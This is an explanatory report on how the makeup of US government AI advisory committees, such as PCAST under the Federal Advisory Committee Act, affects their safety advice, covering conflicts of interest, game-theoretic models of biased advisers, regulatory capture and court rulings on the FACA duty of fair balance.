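# How the Membership of Government AI Advisory Bodies Shapes Their Safety Advice

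## What government advisory bodies do and who sits on them

On October 15, 2026, a White House task force on artificial intelligence asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of outside advisers, to assess the risks of AI. The request covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Nearly all of PCAST's first thirteen appointees run, used to run or invest in technology companies. Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) counted one university scientist among them.

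An advisory body is a group, drawn at least partly from outside government, that makes recommendations but not decisions. Governments set them up to get knowledge their own staff lack, to hear from people a decision will affect, and sometimes to lend credibility to something they already want to do. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs most of the committees that advise the executive branch. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) reports that 1,019 committees with 77,614 members were active in fiscal year 2017. They held 7,885 meetings and issued 630 reports, at a cost of about $380 million. The number of committees has since fallen; the Trump administration abolished about 160 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*.

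Unlike an advisory body, a regulator can make legally binding rules. In 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from fifty parts per billion to ten. The National Drinking Water Advisory Council had a role in the decision, but it could only recommend a limit.

A testing institute produces measurements, usually with government staff. The American one for AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI products. Its independence is also in question. Its officials have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The concern here is pressure from higher up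 in government rather than members' outside interests.

A lobbyist argues for a client from outside the committee. A Justice Department opinion, *Applicability of 18 U.S.C. § 219 to Members of Federal Advisory Committees*, classed people who speak for a group before an agency, but have no committee seat, as witnesses with no official function. A committee member may hold the same views and earn the same salary as a lobbyist, but helps write the committee's advice.

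### From appointment to response

The head of an agency normally has the final say on who sits on its advisory committees, unless a statute or the President directs otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). Some agencies invite nominations from the public, though FACA does not require it. When an agency creates a committee at its own discretion, it must write a plan for balanced membership that states where it will look for candidates, which officials will judge the balance, and what kinds of expertise or interests it intends to include. Congress sometimes sets the membership rules, for example by requiring advisory committees on workplace safety to represent employers and workers equally.

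The government largely controls a committee's charge, the question it has to answer. Every committee has a charter that states its scope and duties. A federal official calls or approves each meeting and, except on presidential committees, approves the agenda, as Nazzaro (2008) told Congress in *Federal Advisory Committee Act* on behalf of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Members still have room in how they interpret the charge. The privacy group EPIC, which sued the Federal Aviation Administration's Drone Advisory Committee in 2018, complains in its own *Federal Advisory Committee Act* that the committee ignored the privacy risks of drones even after identifying privacy as a top public concern. EPIC was a party to the dispute and its account is partisan, but the example illustrates how a topic can drop out without anyone voting against it.

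Committee members then gather evidence by reading studies, questioning witnesses and drawing on what they know from their own jobs. Members from the affected companies may know things that nobody else knows, but they may also be readier to believe what suits those companies. The studies can also be biased. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Boyd and Bero, 2006), a review for the World Health Organization, reports that industry funding of research is associated with results that favour the sponsor.

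A few members or the committee's staff often write the draft, and everyone else reacts to it. Outsiders probably know least about this stage. The drone committee did much of its work in subcommittees closed to the public, and it released hundreds of pages of records only after EPIC's lawsuit.

Some committees then vote on each question and publish the count. Others look for wording that everyone can accept, and either leave disagreement out or record it in a minority statement. Voting rights can also affect whether FACA covers a panel. In 2005, a federal appeals court held that outsiders could join the meetings of a panel advising the President without bringing it under FACA, as long as they had no vote or veto.

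Finally, federal officials decide whether to carry out a committee's recommendations. POGO's *Federal Advisory Committees*, a letter from a member of a committee that the government had just abolished, lists this among FACA's key requirements. The first readers of PCAST's report on AI will be a task force whose heads, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*, are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Officials can also respond by changing the committee. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of a broad range of its expert boards, then made new appointments to its main advisory council. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, now on PCAST, was among those dismissed and later reappointed. Members who want to stay therefore have some reason to consider what officials want to hear.

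### Kinds of member

US law classifies members of advisory bodies by the capacity in which they serve, and these categories do not match the job categories people ordinarily use.

A special government employee is a temporary federal employee who may serve at most 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. Agencies choose these members for their expertise and expect them to give their own best judgment on behalf of the government. They are subject to federal ethics law and must file a financial disclosure form. A representative member speaks for an outside group, such as an industry, a union or an environmental organisation, and is expected to be partial. Representatives are not government employees, so agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest. An official can also sit *ex officio*, meaning that their federal post gives them a seat, which they lose when they leave the post.

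"Academic", "civil society" and "industry" describe where a person works. An academic has a post at a university or research institute, and a civil society member comes from a charity, campaign group or similar body. Neither label establishes the person's finances or the legal capacity in which the person serves. For example, a computer science professor who owns shares in an AI company may serve as a special government employee, and she has a stake in what the committee recommends. A researcher who codes her as either "academic" or "industry" will miss either the shares or the fact that no company can dismiss her. People also change jobs. David Michaels, whom Bloomberg Law interviewed about advisory panels, ran the federal workplace safety agency, served on panels himself and is now a professor. Sources can also label the same member differently. Taylor counts the physicist John Martinis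 as PCAST's one university scientist, while Deseret News (2026) lists him as a "Google physicist".

The legal labels are no more reliable. From 2005 to 2007, special government employees rose from about 28 to about 32 percent of committee members across the government, while representatives fell from just over 17 to about 16 percent. Most of the rest were government staff or reviewers of research grants. But Nazzaro doubted that agencies were applying the labels correctly. Three of the nine agencies her office examined had made most or all of their members representatives, including people whose independent judgment they wanted. One agency listed the advisory committee itself as the group its members represented. Others listed "academia", which is not an interest group in the guidance's sense. The federal ethics office worried that some agencies were choosing the representative label mainly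 to spare members the disclosure form.

### Conflicts of interest and waivers

A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could sway a member's judgment. Boyd and Bero describe it in terms of a primary interest, such as patients' welfare, and a secondary one, such as the member's own income. The term describes the member's situation, and someone with a conflict may still give honest and correct advice. Members can also be badly biased without a conflict, for reasons that have nothing to do with money.

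How many members count as having a conflict of interest depends on the organisation's disclosure policy, so the same committee could have several conflicts under one policy and none under another. Organisations differ in whether they ask about salaries, consulting fees, research grants, shares, patents, royalties and gifts. Some ask about any sum, while others ask only about income above $250 a year or holdings above $10,000. The period covered can be the current year or the past five, and some organisations also ask about a member's spouse or employer.

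Organisations that find a conflict can publish it, limit the member's part in the work, or exclude the member. They can also grant a waiver, which officially permits the member to take part anyway. For a special government employee, the appointing official may grant one if the conflict is not significant or if the need for the member's services outweighs it. This standard is looser than the one for regular federal staff. Boyd and Bero found no good evidence on which way of handling conflicts works best, but they did find that disclosure alone does not remove the bias towards sponsors in published research.

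In the United States, special government employees may take part in a matter that affects their outside employer if it affects the employer only as one of a class. An engineer at an AI company could therefore advise on a rule for all AI developers. This exemption does not cover shares in the employer, so an engineer who holds stock would need a waiver or another exemption. But the underlying prohibition applies only to "particular matters", meaning decisions about specific people or an identifiable class of them. Very general advice about the risks of AI may fall outside it, so even a member with large holdings might not need a waiver. The absence of waivers is therefore weak evidence that a panel has no financial ties.

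### Measuring industry weight and advice

The simplest measure of industry's weight on an advisory body is its share of the seats. A body is industry-heavy when a majority of its members work for, own or invest in companies that its advice affects. For US committees, researchers can start with the General Services Administration's public database, which covers members, meetings, costs and recommendations. It is harder to decide which companies the advice affects. Two of PCAST's first appointees run nuclear energy companies, and whether they count as industry on a question about AI depends on whether one sees their firms as suppliers to data centres. The number of members can also change. PCAST may have up to 24, and the White House promised more appointments in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026).

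Counting seats gives the same weight to a member with a small consulting contract as to a founder with billions in stock. Financial ties measure the stake more directly, but they are harder to observe because the standard federal disclosure form is confidential and does not require amounts. Two other measures are who chairs the committee and who drafts its text. The chair can decide who speaks, which disagreements get time and when discussion ends, while the drafter chooses the starting text that other members must argue against. A panel with three industry members out of ten may lean further towards industry than one with six if the three include the chair and write the text.

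Advice can differ in several ways. Suppose two panels are asked whether AI developers should test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The panels may differ in direction, with one favouring testing and the other opposing it. They may agree on testing but differ in strictness, with one setting a much lower threshold for holding a model back. They may differ in bindingness, with one recommending a law and the other a voluntary pledge. One may leave out a topic, such as models that companies use internally and never release. One report may also be unanimous while the other includes a dissent from four of ten members. A study that records only direction would score a strict legal duty and a loose pledge as the same advice.

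An industry-heavy panel does not necessarily give worse advice. It might recommend a looser standard because its members want to save money, or because they know the stricter test does not work. To tell which, a researcher needs an outside check on quality, such as later events or an independent review of the reasoning.

### The selection problem

The main difficulty in learning how membership affects advice is that governments tend to choose members who already agree with them. Feinstein and Hemel examined the campaign donations of more than one thousand randomly selected committee members over twenty-one years and four administrations. Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, although FACA requires a fair balance of views. Members' politics did not follow those of the current Congress or the one that had created the committee. Agencies were also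 more likely to create and convene committees when their career staff disagreed with the administration, so whether a committee exists is partly a political choice.

Now take a government that dislikes regulation. It fills a panel with executives, gives the panel a narrow charge, and receives advice against regulation. The executives may have caused that result. But the same government might have found ten professors who dislike regulation, given them the same charge and received the same advice. A little algebra makes the problem exact. Suppose that

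advice = *b* × industry share + *c* × government's preference + other influences,

where higher numbers mean lighter regulation and the other influences are unrelated to the industry share. A researcher who compares many panels and leaves out the government's preference will not estimate *b*. The estimate will tend towards *b* + *c* × *d*, where *d* is the average rise in that preference for each unit of industry share. If *b* is zero, so that industry members make no difference whatever, the comparison will still show an effect as long as *c* and *d* are both positive.

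It is uncertain how large *d* is for industry seats. Donations show a member's party, but business people give to both parties. Leaders also don't always gain by picking like-minded advisers. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. In some cases, as the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader drops the aligned adviser because doing so keeps the informed one truthful. A government might then seat industry experts because it disagrees with them and needs what they know, and *d* could even be negative.

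Some kinds of evidence suffer less from the problem. Members of one committee who vote on the same question share a charge, a body of evidence and usually an appointing authority, so differences in these cannot explain a gap between the votes of members with and without industry ties. The gap could still come from how the authority chose each member. When an official replaces a committee's members partway through its work, the committee's advice can be compared before and after the change, but the official usually wants different advice and may change the question at the same time.

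## Theories of how membership changes advice

Suppose two governments with identical preferences each appoint a panel on AI testing, and one panel has more company employees than the other. The employees could change the advice in at least five ways. They can vote on it. They know things that other members don't, and choose how much to share. They can influence which questions the panel considers. They may bring a professional outlook that makes certain conclusions seem obvious. And members who depend on the companies for money or access may withhold criticism.

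### Voting weight

Votes are the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a nine-member board decides by majority whether to recommend requiring developers to test their models before release. If each member privately reaches the right answer with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and all nine vote their judgment, at least five will be right about 90% of the time. The board will therefore back the requirement about 90% of the time when it is warranted and about 10% of the time when it is not.

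Now suppose that three members always vote no. The requirement then needs five yes votes from the other six. If it is warranted, its chance of passing is 6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶, or 42%. If it is unwarranted, the chance is 6 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7 + 0.3⁶, or 1%. So a third of the seats is enough to block most warranted requirements. With four members who always vote no, the 42% falls to 17%, and with five the board never recommends testing.

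A government that excludes everyone with a stake from the board may have to accept less expert members. Suppose it finds nine neutral people who are each right with probability 0.6. The board backs a warranted requirement 73% of the time and an unwarranted one 27% of the time. The last two columns of the table give the probability that an official who started at 50% should assign to the requirement being warranted after hearing the board's result.

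| Board of nine | Backs a warranted requirement | Backs an unwarranted requirement | Chance it is warranted after a yes | Chance it is warranted after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vote their judgment, each right 70% of the time | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| As above, but three always vote no | 42% | 1% | 97% | 37% |
| All vote their judgment, each right 60% of the time | 73% | 27% | 73% | 27% |

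A yes from the biased board is the strongest evidence. It is about 38 times as likely when the requirement is warranted as when it is not, compared with 2.75 times for the less expert neutral board. A no from the biased board is weak evidence, because it is only 1.7 times as likely when the requirement is unwarranted as when it is warranted. The same ratio is 2.75 for the less expert neutral board and 9 for the expert neutral one.

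The political science paper *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. It builds on a 1985 model by Calvert, in which a rational decision maker should sometimes favour sources that lean towards the decision maker's existing beliefs.

The better board for the official depends on how often requirements are warranted. If half of them are, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an official who follows the vote is right 70% of the time with the biased board and 73% with the neutral, less expert one. If fewer than about 45% are warranted, the biased board does better. If releasing a dangerous model untested does more harm than testing a safe one, the comparison shifts towards the neutral board.

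An official who can see how each member voted does not have to follow the result. Suppose the biased board rejects a requirement by five votes to four, and three of the five would have voted no anyway. The other six members split four to two in favour. That split is 5.4 times as likely if the requirement is warranted as if it is not, so the votes are evidence for the requirement even though the board rejected it.

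These assumptions are crude. Few people with company ties would vote the same way on everything, and members who talk before voting do not make independent mistakes.

### What advisers reveal

Much of a member's influence probably comes from what they tell the others. Economists model this in two main ways, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In one, advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. In the other, known as cheap talk, they can say anything without any direct penalty.

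An employee who knows of ten test results can mislead an official without saying anything false, by reporting only the seven reassuring ones. If the official knows that ten tests took place, they can ask for the other three or assume the worst about them, and that suspicion gives the employee a reason to disclose. This safeguard fails when the official doesn't know what to ask for. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in early 2024. In nine interviews, the experts named companies' management of information as an important channel of influence. Their examples included companies' silence about what their training data contain.

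*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. Let θ be the rule that would be best for the public, on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 1 (lightest), with every value equally likely. An adviser knows θ, but the official who chooses the rule *a* does not. The official loses (*a* − θ)², and so wants to match θ exactly. The adviser loses (*a* − θ − *b*)², and so wants a rule lighter than θ by *b*, the adviser's bias.

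Let *b* be 0.1. If the official believed exact reports, the adviser would add 0.1 to the truth. The official could subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the adviser would add 0.2, and so on. Exact reports are therefore worthless, but vague ones can still be credible. The adviser can divide the scale into intervals and report only which interval θ lies in. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the condition that the boundaries between intervals must satisfy:

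θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*.

With two intervals, the boundaries are 0, some point *x*, and 1. The condition becomes 1 = 2*x* + 4*b*, so *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*, which is 0.3. The adviser says "strict" if θ is below 0.3 and "light" if it is above. The official then knows only the interval and picks its middle, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees that θ is exactly 0.3 would like a rule of 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, and so does not care which message to send. The adviser prefers to say "strict" when θ is lower than 0.3 and "light" when it is higher, and so has no reason to misreport the interval.

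With three intervals, the first boundary would be at (1 − 12*b*)/3, which is negative when *b* is 0.1, so the adviser can send at most two messages. If *b* is 0.05, three messages are possible, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. If *b* is 0.25 or more, even two intervals are impossible, and nothing the adviser says is credible.

A biased adviser can still be very useful. At a bias of 0.1, advice reduces the official's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. Advising "strict", which goes against the adviser's interest, also narrows θ to an interval less than half as wide as advising "light" does. Vagueness hurts the adviser too, so companies have some interest in sending people whom officials will believe. But trust can fail only because each side expects it to. Wolitzky notes that there is always an outcome in which the official ignores the adviser, who therefore has no reason to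 say anything useful.

The model has only one issue, and more honest advice may be possible with two. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which good the buyer takes, so he can honestly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Likewise, an AI company's employee who resists all testing rules equally might give honest advice on whether cybersecurity or biosecurity tests matter more.

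### Advisers with opposed interests

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second adviser, who also knows θ. The two speak in turn, and each hears what the other says. If both are biased in the same direction, the official gains nothing from consulting the more biased one. In one example, an adviser with a bias of 1/40, consulted alone, leaves the official with an average squared error of 0.0083. If the official also listens to a second adviser, with a bias of 1/9 in the same direction, the error rises to at least 0.0247. A panel with five employees of companies that want the same thing may therefore be no more informative than a panel with one of them, although in practice the five would know different things.

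Opposed advisers can do much better. Suppose a company employee wants a rule 0.1 lighter than the best one, while a campaigner wants one stricter than the best. The campaigner proposes a rule first. The official adopts it unless the employee proposes one at least 0.2 lighter, in which case the official adopts the employee's rule.

If the best rule is 0.5, the employee's favourite is 0.6. If the campaigner truthfully says 0.5, the employee gains nothing by objecting, because the nearest permitted objection, 0.7, is as far from 0.6 as 0.5 is. If the campaigner exaggerates and says 0.4, the employee objects with 0.6 and gets it. That is lighter than 0.5, the rule the campaigner would have got by being honest, so the campaigner tells the truth. The same reasoning holds for any best rule θ below 1 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.8. The official therefore learns the best rule exactly over four fifths of the scale,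 whereas the employee alone could have revealed only whether it was above or below 0.3. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with rebuttals can reveal the best rule over the whole scale.

The method fails if both advisers are extremists, defined here as having a bias of 0.5 or more. Two extremists reveal nothing, whether the official consults them separately or together. A single extremist can still help, unless that adviser speaks last. Lu (2017) examined advisers whose own observations contain some error. Full revelation is then impossible, and the best advisers have small, opposite biases.

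The assumption that both sides know θ is probably the biggest problem with applying this model to AI. A campaigner who has never seen a company's internal test results cannot tell when the company's employee is exaggerating. Appointing critics alongside company staff may achieve little unless the critics can see the same evidence.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, offer a different reason for having opposed advisers, which is that they search harder for evidence. Suppose that arguments for and against a testing requirement both take work to find, and that advisers' rewards depend only on the final decision. An adviser asked to look for both has little reason to try, because if they find both, the two may cancel out and leave the decision unchanged. Two advocates who each gain when their own side wins will both search hard. They may also hide evidence that helps the other side,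 so the official depends on each advocate being able to expose the other. If the companies can pay for far more research than their critics can, the evidence will still be lopsided.

### Agenda, outlook and dependence

None of these models explains who chooses the questions an advisory body considers. A board that spends its year deciding which voluntary tests companies should adopt may never vote on whether testing should be compulsory. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. One expert, who had worked in Congress, said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more data and can produce more of it. Another complained that companies choose the measures of harm, for example by treating demographic variety in generated images as the main test of AI ethics. Members of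 a government panel have their best chance to influence the agenda when they interpret the panel's mandate and choose what to measure.

A shared professional outlook can change advice even when nobody has anything to gain. The nine-member board is right 90% of the time only because its members make different mistakes. If they all learned the subject in the same few laboratories and make the same mistakes, the board is right 70% of the time, no better than a single member. Wei and colleagues class shared backgrounds and deference to status as cultural capture. In seven interviews, experts worried about the status of company executives or technical staff, and one said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date. The shared view may be correct, but if it is wrong, a panel of insiders would find it hard to notice, and professors trained in the same laboratories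 may miss it too.

Dependence on companies can also affect the advice of members who do not work for one. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. That figure includes everything from a small award long ago to a current salary, so it is weak evidence of how many professors would hold back today. Access may matter more than money. Wei and colleagues point out that academics who study large models often need computing power that only companies have. A researcher who relies on it has a reason to be tactful. There may be harsher pressures as well. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, which summarizes *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), lists retaliation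 against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers among the industry's methods.

Self-censorship is hard to tell apart from sincere agreement. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies can support people who already share their views, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their mind. An academic who receives company funding and opposes regulation may have opposed it before getting the money. Members can also silence themselves to protect their reputations. Krishna and Morgan describe a model by Ottaviani and Sorensen in which experts care only about being proved right. When these experts speak one after another, the later ones may ignore what they know and agree with the earlier ones. If the first speaker on a panel is a well-known AI executive, the other members may agree for that reason alone.

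### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of public policy towards a regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) draws on classic accounts by two economists, George Stigler and Mancur Olson. Stigler concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Olson had earlier explained why the public does not stop them. A rule may be worth a lot to a few companies while costing each citizen very little, so only the companies organise. Dickinson, who opposes most laws written specifically for new technologies, expects the largest technology companies to shape such laws and use them to shut out competitors.

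On that account, an industry-heavy panel might recommend rules that are too strict, such as a licence that only the largest developers can afford. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed instead feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors. Others described subtler aims, such as moving duties from the companies that develop models to the companies that use them, or turning a large company's existing practices into law so that its competitors have to pay to catch up. AI companies also want different things, so a panel's advice may depend on which companies have seats.

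Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it causes an outcome against the public interest. This makes capture hard to establish, since the experts they interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. The sample was small, none of the experts worked for a general-purpose AI developer at the time, and the interviews took place in January and February 2024. Birhane and colleagues go further and describe the industry's influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that capture can happen without corruption and that interests other than the AI industry could also sway a regulator.

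Most of this literature concerns lobbying, political donations, and people moving between government and industry. Wei and colleagues mention advisory councils only in a footnote, suggesting that too many industry seats could make capture easier. This idea is a reasonable extension of the theory, but they did not test it in their interviews.

In one version of capture theory, called information capture, companies gain influence by supplying more technical material than officials or critics can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this by analysing 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Businesses were not reliably more likely than others to cite their own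 work. These findings count against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with references, at least in public comments. They are weaker evidence about committees, where a company employee can describe unpublished results in conversation without citing anything.

### The case for company expertise

The main argument for industry members is that company staff know things outsiders don't. They have worked with models before release, seen tests fail and learned what safety measures cost. Ball argues that only the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) could take primary responsibility for tasks such as monitoring for illicit use and research on controlling models. A panel without such people might recommend a test that doesn't work, or overlook a danger that every engineer in the industry knows about. Wei and colleagues are concerned about capture,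 but still call some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

Officials seem to value what companies know. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. But this knowledge often comes mixed with advocacy. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave helpful information along with points that suited the company.

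The voting example can show how much this knowledge might help. Suppose six neutral members would each be right 60% of the time on their own, and three company employees explain enough to raise this to 70%. If the employees also vote, and always vote no, the board is the biased one in the table. It is right 70% of the time when half of the requirements are warranted, slightly less often than nine neutral members who never heard from the companies. If the employees explain but do not vote, the six neutral members back a warranted requirement 74% of the time and an unwarranted one 7% of the time, counting a tie as a no, so they are right 84% of the time overall.

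Expertise is a good reason to hear from company staff, but a weaker reason to give them votes. This assumes that they would be equally forthcoming without a vote and that what they say is accurate. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from sharing the most useful facts whether or not they have a vote. Knowledge can also make up for only so much bias. In the model by Migrow and colleagues, a leader eventually replaces the better informed adviser if that adviser's bias keeps growing.

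### Predictions

If voting weight matters, members with company ties should vote differently from colleagues who heard the same evidence on the same question. Their votes should change the outcome mainly when the others are divided. The effect should also begin well before industry has a majority. In the nine-member example, each extra member who always votes no lowers the chance of backing a warranted requirement by between 10 and 25 percentage points, including the fifth, who brings it to zero. Requirements backed by an industry-heavy panel should also turn out to be warranted more often than those backed by a neutral one.

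Selective disclosure and control of the agenda would affect what reports leave out. Industry-heavy panels would likely omit facts known only to companies more often, and leave questions such as compulsory testing undiscussed, even if every vote is unanimous. Critics on the panel would likely reduce the omission of facts if they had access to the companies' evidence, but have little effect on it otherwise.

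Researchers could look at who replaces whom to separate the effect of shared outlook from that of financial interest. If outlook is what matters, replacing company employees with professors from the same research community should change the advice very little, while replacing them with people from other fields should change it more. If financial interest matters, academics with company funding should side with company employees more often than other academics do, and should be more critical in anonymous surveys than in reports that carry their names.

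Under Stigler's account of capture, large companies should favour strict rules that their smaller competitors cannot meet, while most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues would expect them to favour weak or voluntary ones. If the argument from expertise is right, panels that lose their industry members should make more technical mistakes. This depends on whether members with industry ties are more expert, which researchers have examined for US drug committees.

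If the selection problem fully explains why panels give different advice, a panel's advice should change when the government's preferences change and stay the same when members leave for unrelated reasons, such as the end of a fixed term.

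## The legal duty of balance and how US courts have applied it

Congress had industry-heavy panels in mind when it passed FACA. A 1972 House report warned that special interest groups could use seats on advisory committees to promote their private concerns. It cited an Industrial Waste Committee where everyone present represented industry, leaving no one to speak for conservation, clean water or consumers. Interfaith Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the passage in a lawsuit about a panel on religious liberty.

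Enforcing FACA could also help show whether membership changes advice. If a court made the government appoint people it did not want, the panel's membership would change while the government's preferences stayed the same. Researchers could then compare the advice before and after with much less worry about the selection problem.

### The text and the rules

Under 5 U.S.C. 1004(b)(2), a committee's membership must be "fairly balanced", both in its members' viewpoints and in relation to the work the committee has to do. Under 1004(b)(3), the directive that sets up the committee must contain "appropriate provisions" to keep its advice from being "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". Congress was therefore worried about influence from the official who picks the members as well as from companies.

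FACA does not define a fair balance or limit the share of industry members. It refers to points of view, not financial interests, so in principle a panel could be balanced even if every member owned shares in AI companies, provided that they disagreed. FACA also refers to the functions a committee performs, so the right mix depends on the question. Engineers from AI companies might reasonably dominate a panel on how to measure a model's hacking skills, but the same membership would be harder to justify for a panel on whether companies should pay for damage from hacking done with their models.

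The General Services Administration (GSA) adds some detail in its rules at 41 CFR 102-3.60. Under the current version, agencies should consider whom a committee's recommendations might affect, decide which expertise or perspectives would help, and then search broadly for candidates. Committees that need technical expertise should include people with relevant qualifications. GSA uses "should" rather than "must" throughout these provisions.

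Until recently, agencies also had to submit a membership balance plan for each committee they created or renewed at their own discretion. In April 2025, GSA's *Federal Management Regulation Federal Advisory Committee Management Planned Revision* (2025) announced changes to align the rules with the administration's deregulation orders. The final rule, GSA's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025), followed on December 16, 2025. It removed the requirement, according to Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling on the federal vaccine committee. Agencies can still write a plan voluntarily, which GSA's *Preparing Membership Balance Plans* had called a best practice. The requirement never covered committees that Congress or the President set up directly. For those, according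 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, whoever drafts the founding law or order is supposed to settle the balance at that point.

FACA's rules on openness are much more specific than its requirement of balance. A committee cannot meet until it has filed a charter. It must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least fifteen days ahead. The public may attend, submit statements, and inspect the committee's minutes, drafts and working papers. A federal official must chair or attend every meeting. A judge can easily check whether a notice appeared on time but has no such test for balance.

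### Taking company advice outside FACA

A government can often avoid these duties when it seeks advice from companies. FACA covers groups that officials establish or use to obtain advice. An official who meets the heads of five AI companies one at a time has probably not created such a group, even if all five give the same advice.

Some joint meetings also fall outside FACA. In 1989, the Supreme Court considered whether the Act covered an American Bar Association committee that the government consulted about judges. The Court said that a literal reading would extend the Act to any group of two or more people from whom the President seeks advice, and it declined to read the Act that broadly. A federal appeals court in Washington later took this as a warning against applying FACA whenever officials informally consult two or more private citizens. Bates (2020) recounts this history in *NAACP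 Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr*, a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

However, an official who gets informal advice from five executives in private can't claim the backing of a balanced panel. The Washington appeals court observed in 1993 that a representative committee gives its recommendations political legitimacy, which officials use to promote the resulting policy.

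FACA also formally exempts any committee made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. A panel of special government employees would not qualify, because they are temporary. But under the 2005 appeals court ruling on presidential panels, company staff can join the meetings of an all-federal panel if they have no vote. FACA's definition of an advisory committee also excludes committees created by the National Academy of Sciences or the National Academy of Public Administration.

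Other statutes add exemptions. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 exempts meetings between federal officials and elected state, local or tribal officials, or employees acting for them. The exemption applies only if nobody else takes part and the meetings deal solely with running federal programmes for which the governments share responsibility.

In 2020, the Justice Department relied on this exemption for a presidential commission on policing. All eighteen commissioners were the kind of officials the exemption covers. But more than twenty outsiders, mostly from businesses and nonprofits, had testified at the commission's meetings, and many had asked and answered questions. The commission was also studying policing as a whole, including possible new laws. Bates held that the commission failed both conditions. He pointed out that almost every broad area of policy, from health care to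 energy, includes some programme shared by federal and state governments, so the department's reading would have exempted most committees.

### Whether courts can judge balance

Courts will not review a decision if the law gives them no standard to judge it by. The government has argued repeatedly that "fairly balanced" is too vague to be a standard.

In an early case, the National Anti-Hunger Coalition sued over the President's Private Sector Survey on Cost Control, which looked for savings in federal programmes. The coalition lost in 1983. The trial court found no imbalance that the coalition could challenge, because the President's purpose was to apply the skills of private-sector leaders who knew how to manage large organisations cheaply. The appeals court agreed, but remarked that FACA was meant to give people directly affected by a committee's work some representation on it. Later plaintiffs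 have relied on that remark. Even so, the ruling gives an administration that says it wants business expertise a ready defence for appointing business people.

In 1989, the same appeals court split three ways over the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods, which had no consumer advocates among its members. The consumer group Public Citizen wanted the committee suspended until it had some. Judge Silberman thought that courts should not decide the matter, because the number of relevant viewpoints was virtually infinite and choosing among them was a political judgment. Judge Friedman reached the question and ruled for the government, reasoning that the committee's work was highly technical, so its viewpoints could be fairly balanced without consumer advocates.

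Judge Edwards disagreed with both other judges. He thought courts could identify viewpoints from members' backgrounds and jobs, without examining their opinions, and presume that industry representatives would tend to favour industry. This approach is easy to apply but, like counting seats, it misses financial ties. Two of the three judges believed that courts could review balance, and a different pair ruled against Public Citizen.

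Companies have also used the balance clause. *Cargill, Inc. v. United States* (1999) concerned industry's representation on a committee connected with the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies workplace hazards. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it could judge the committee's balance but decided that no further representative was necessary.

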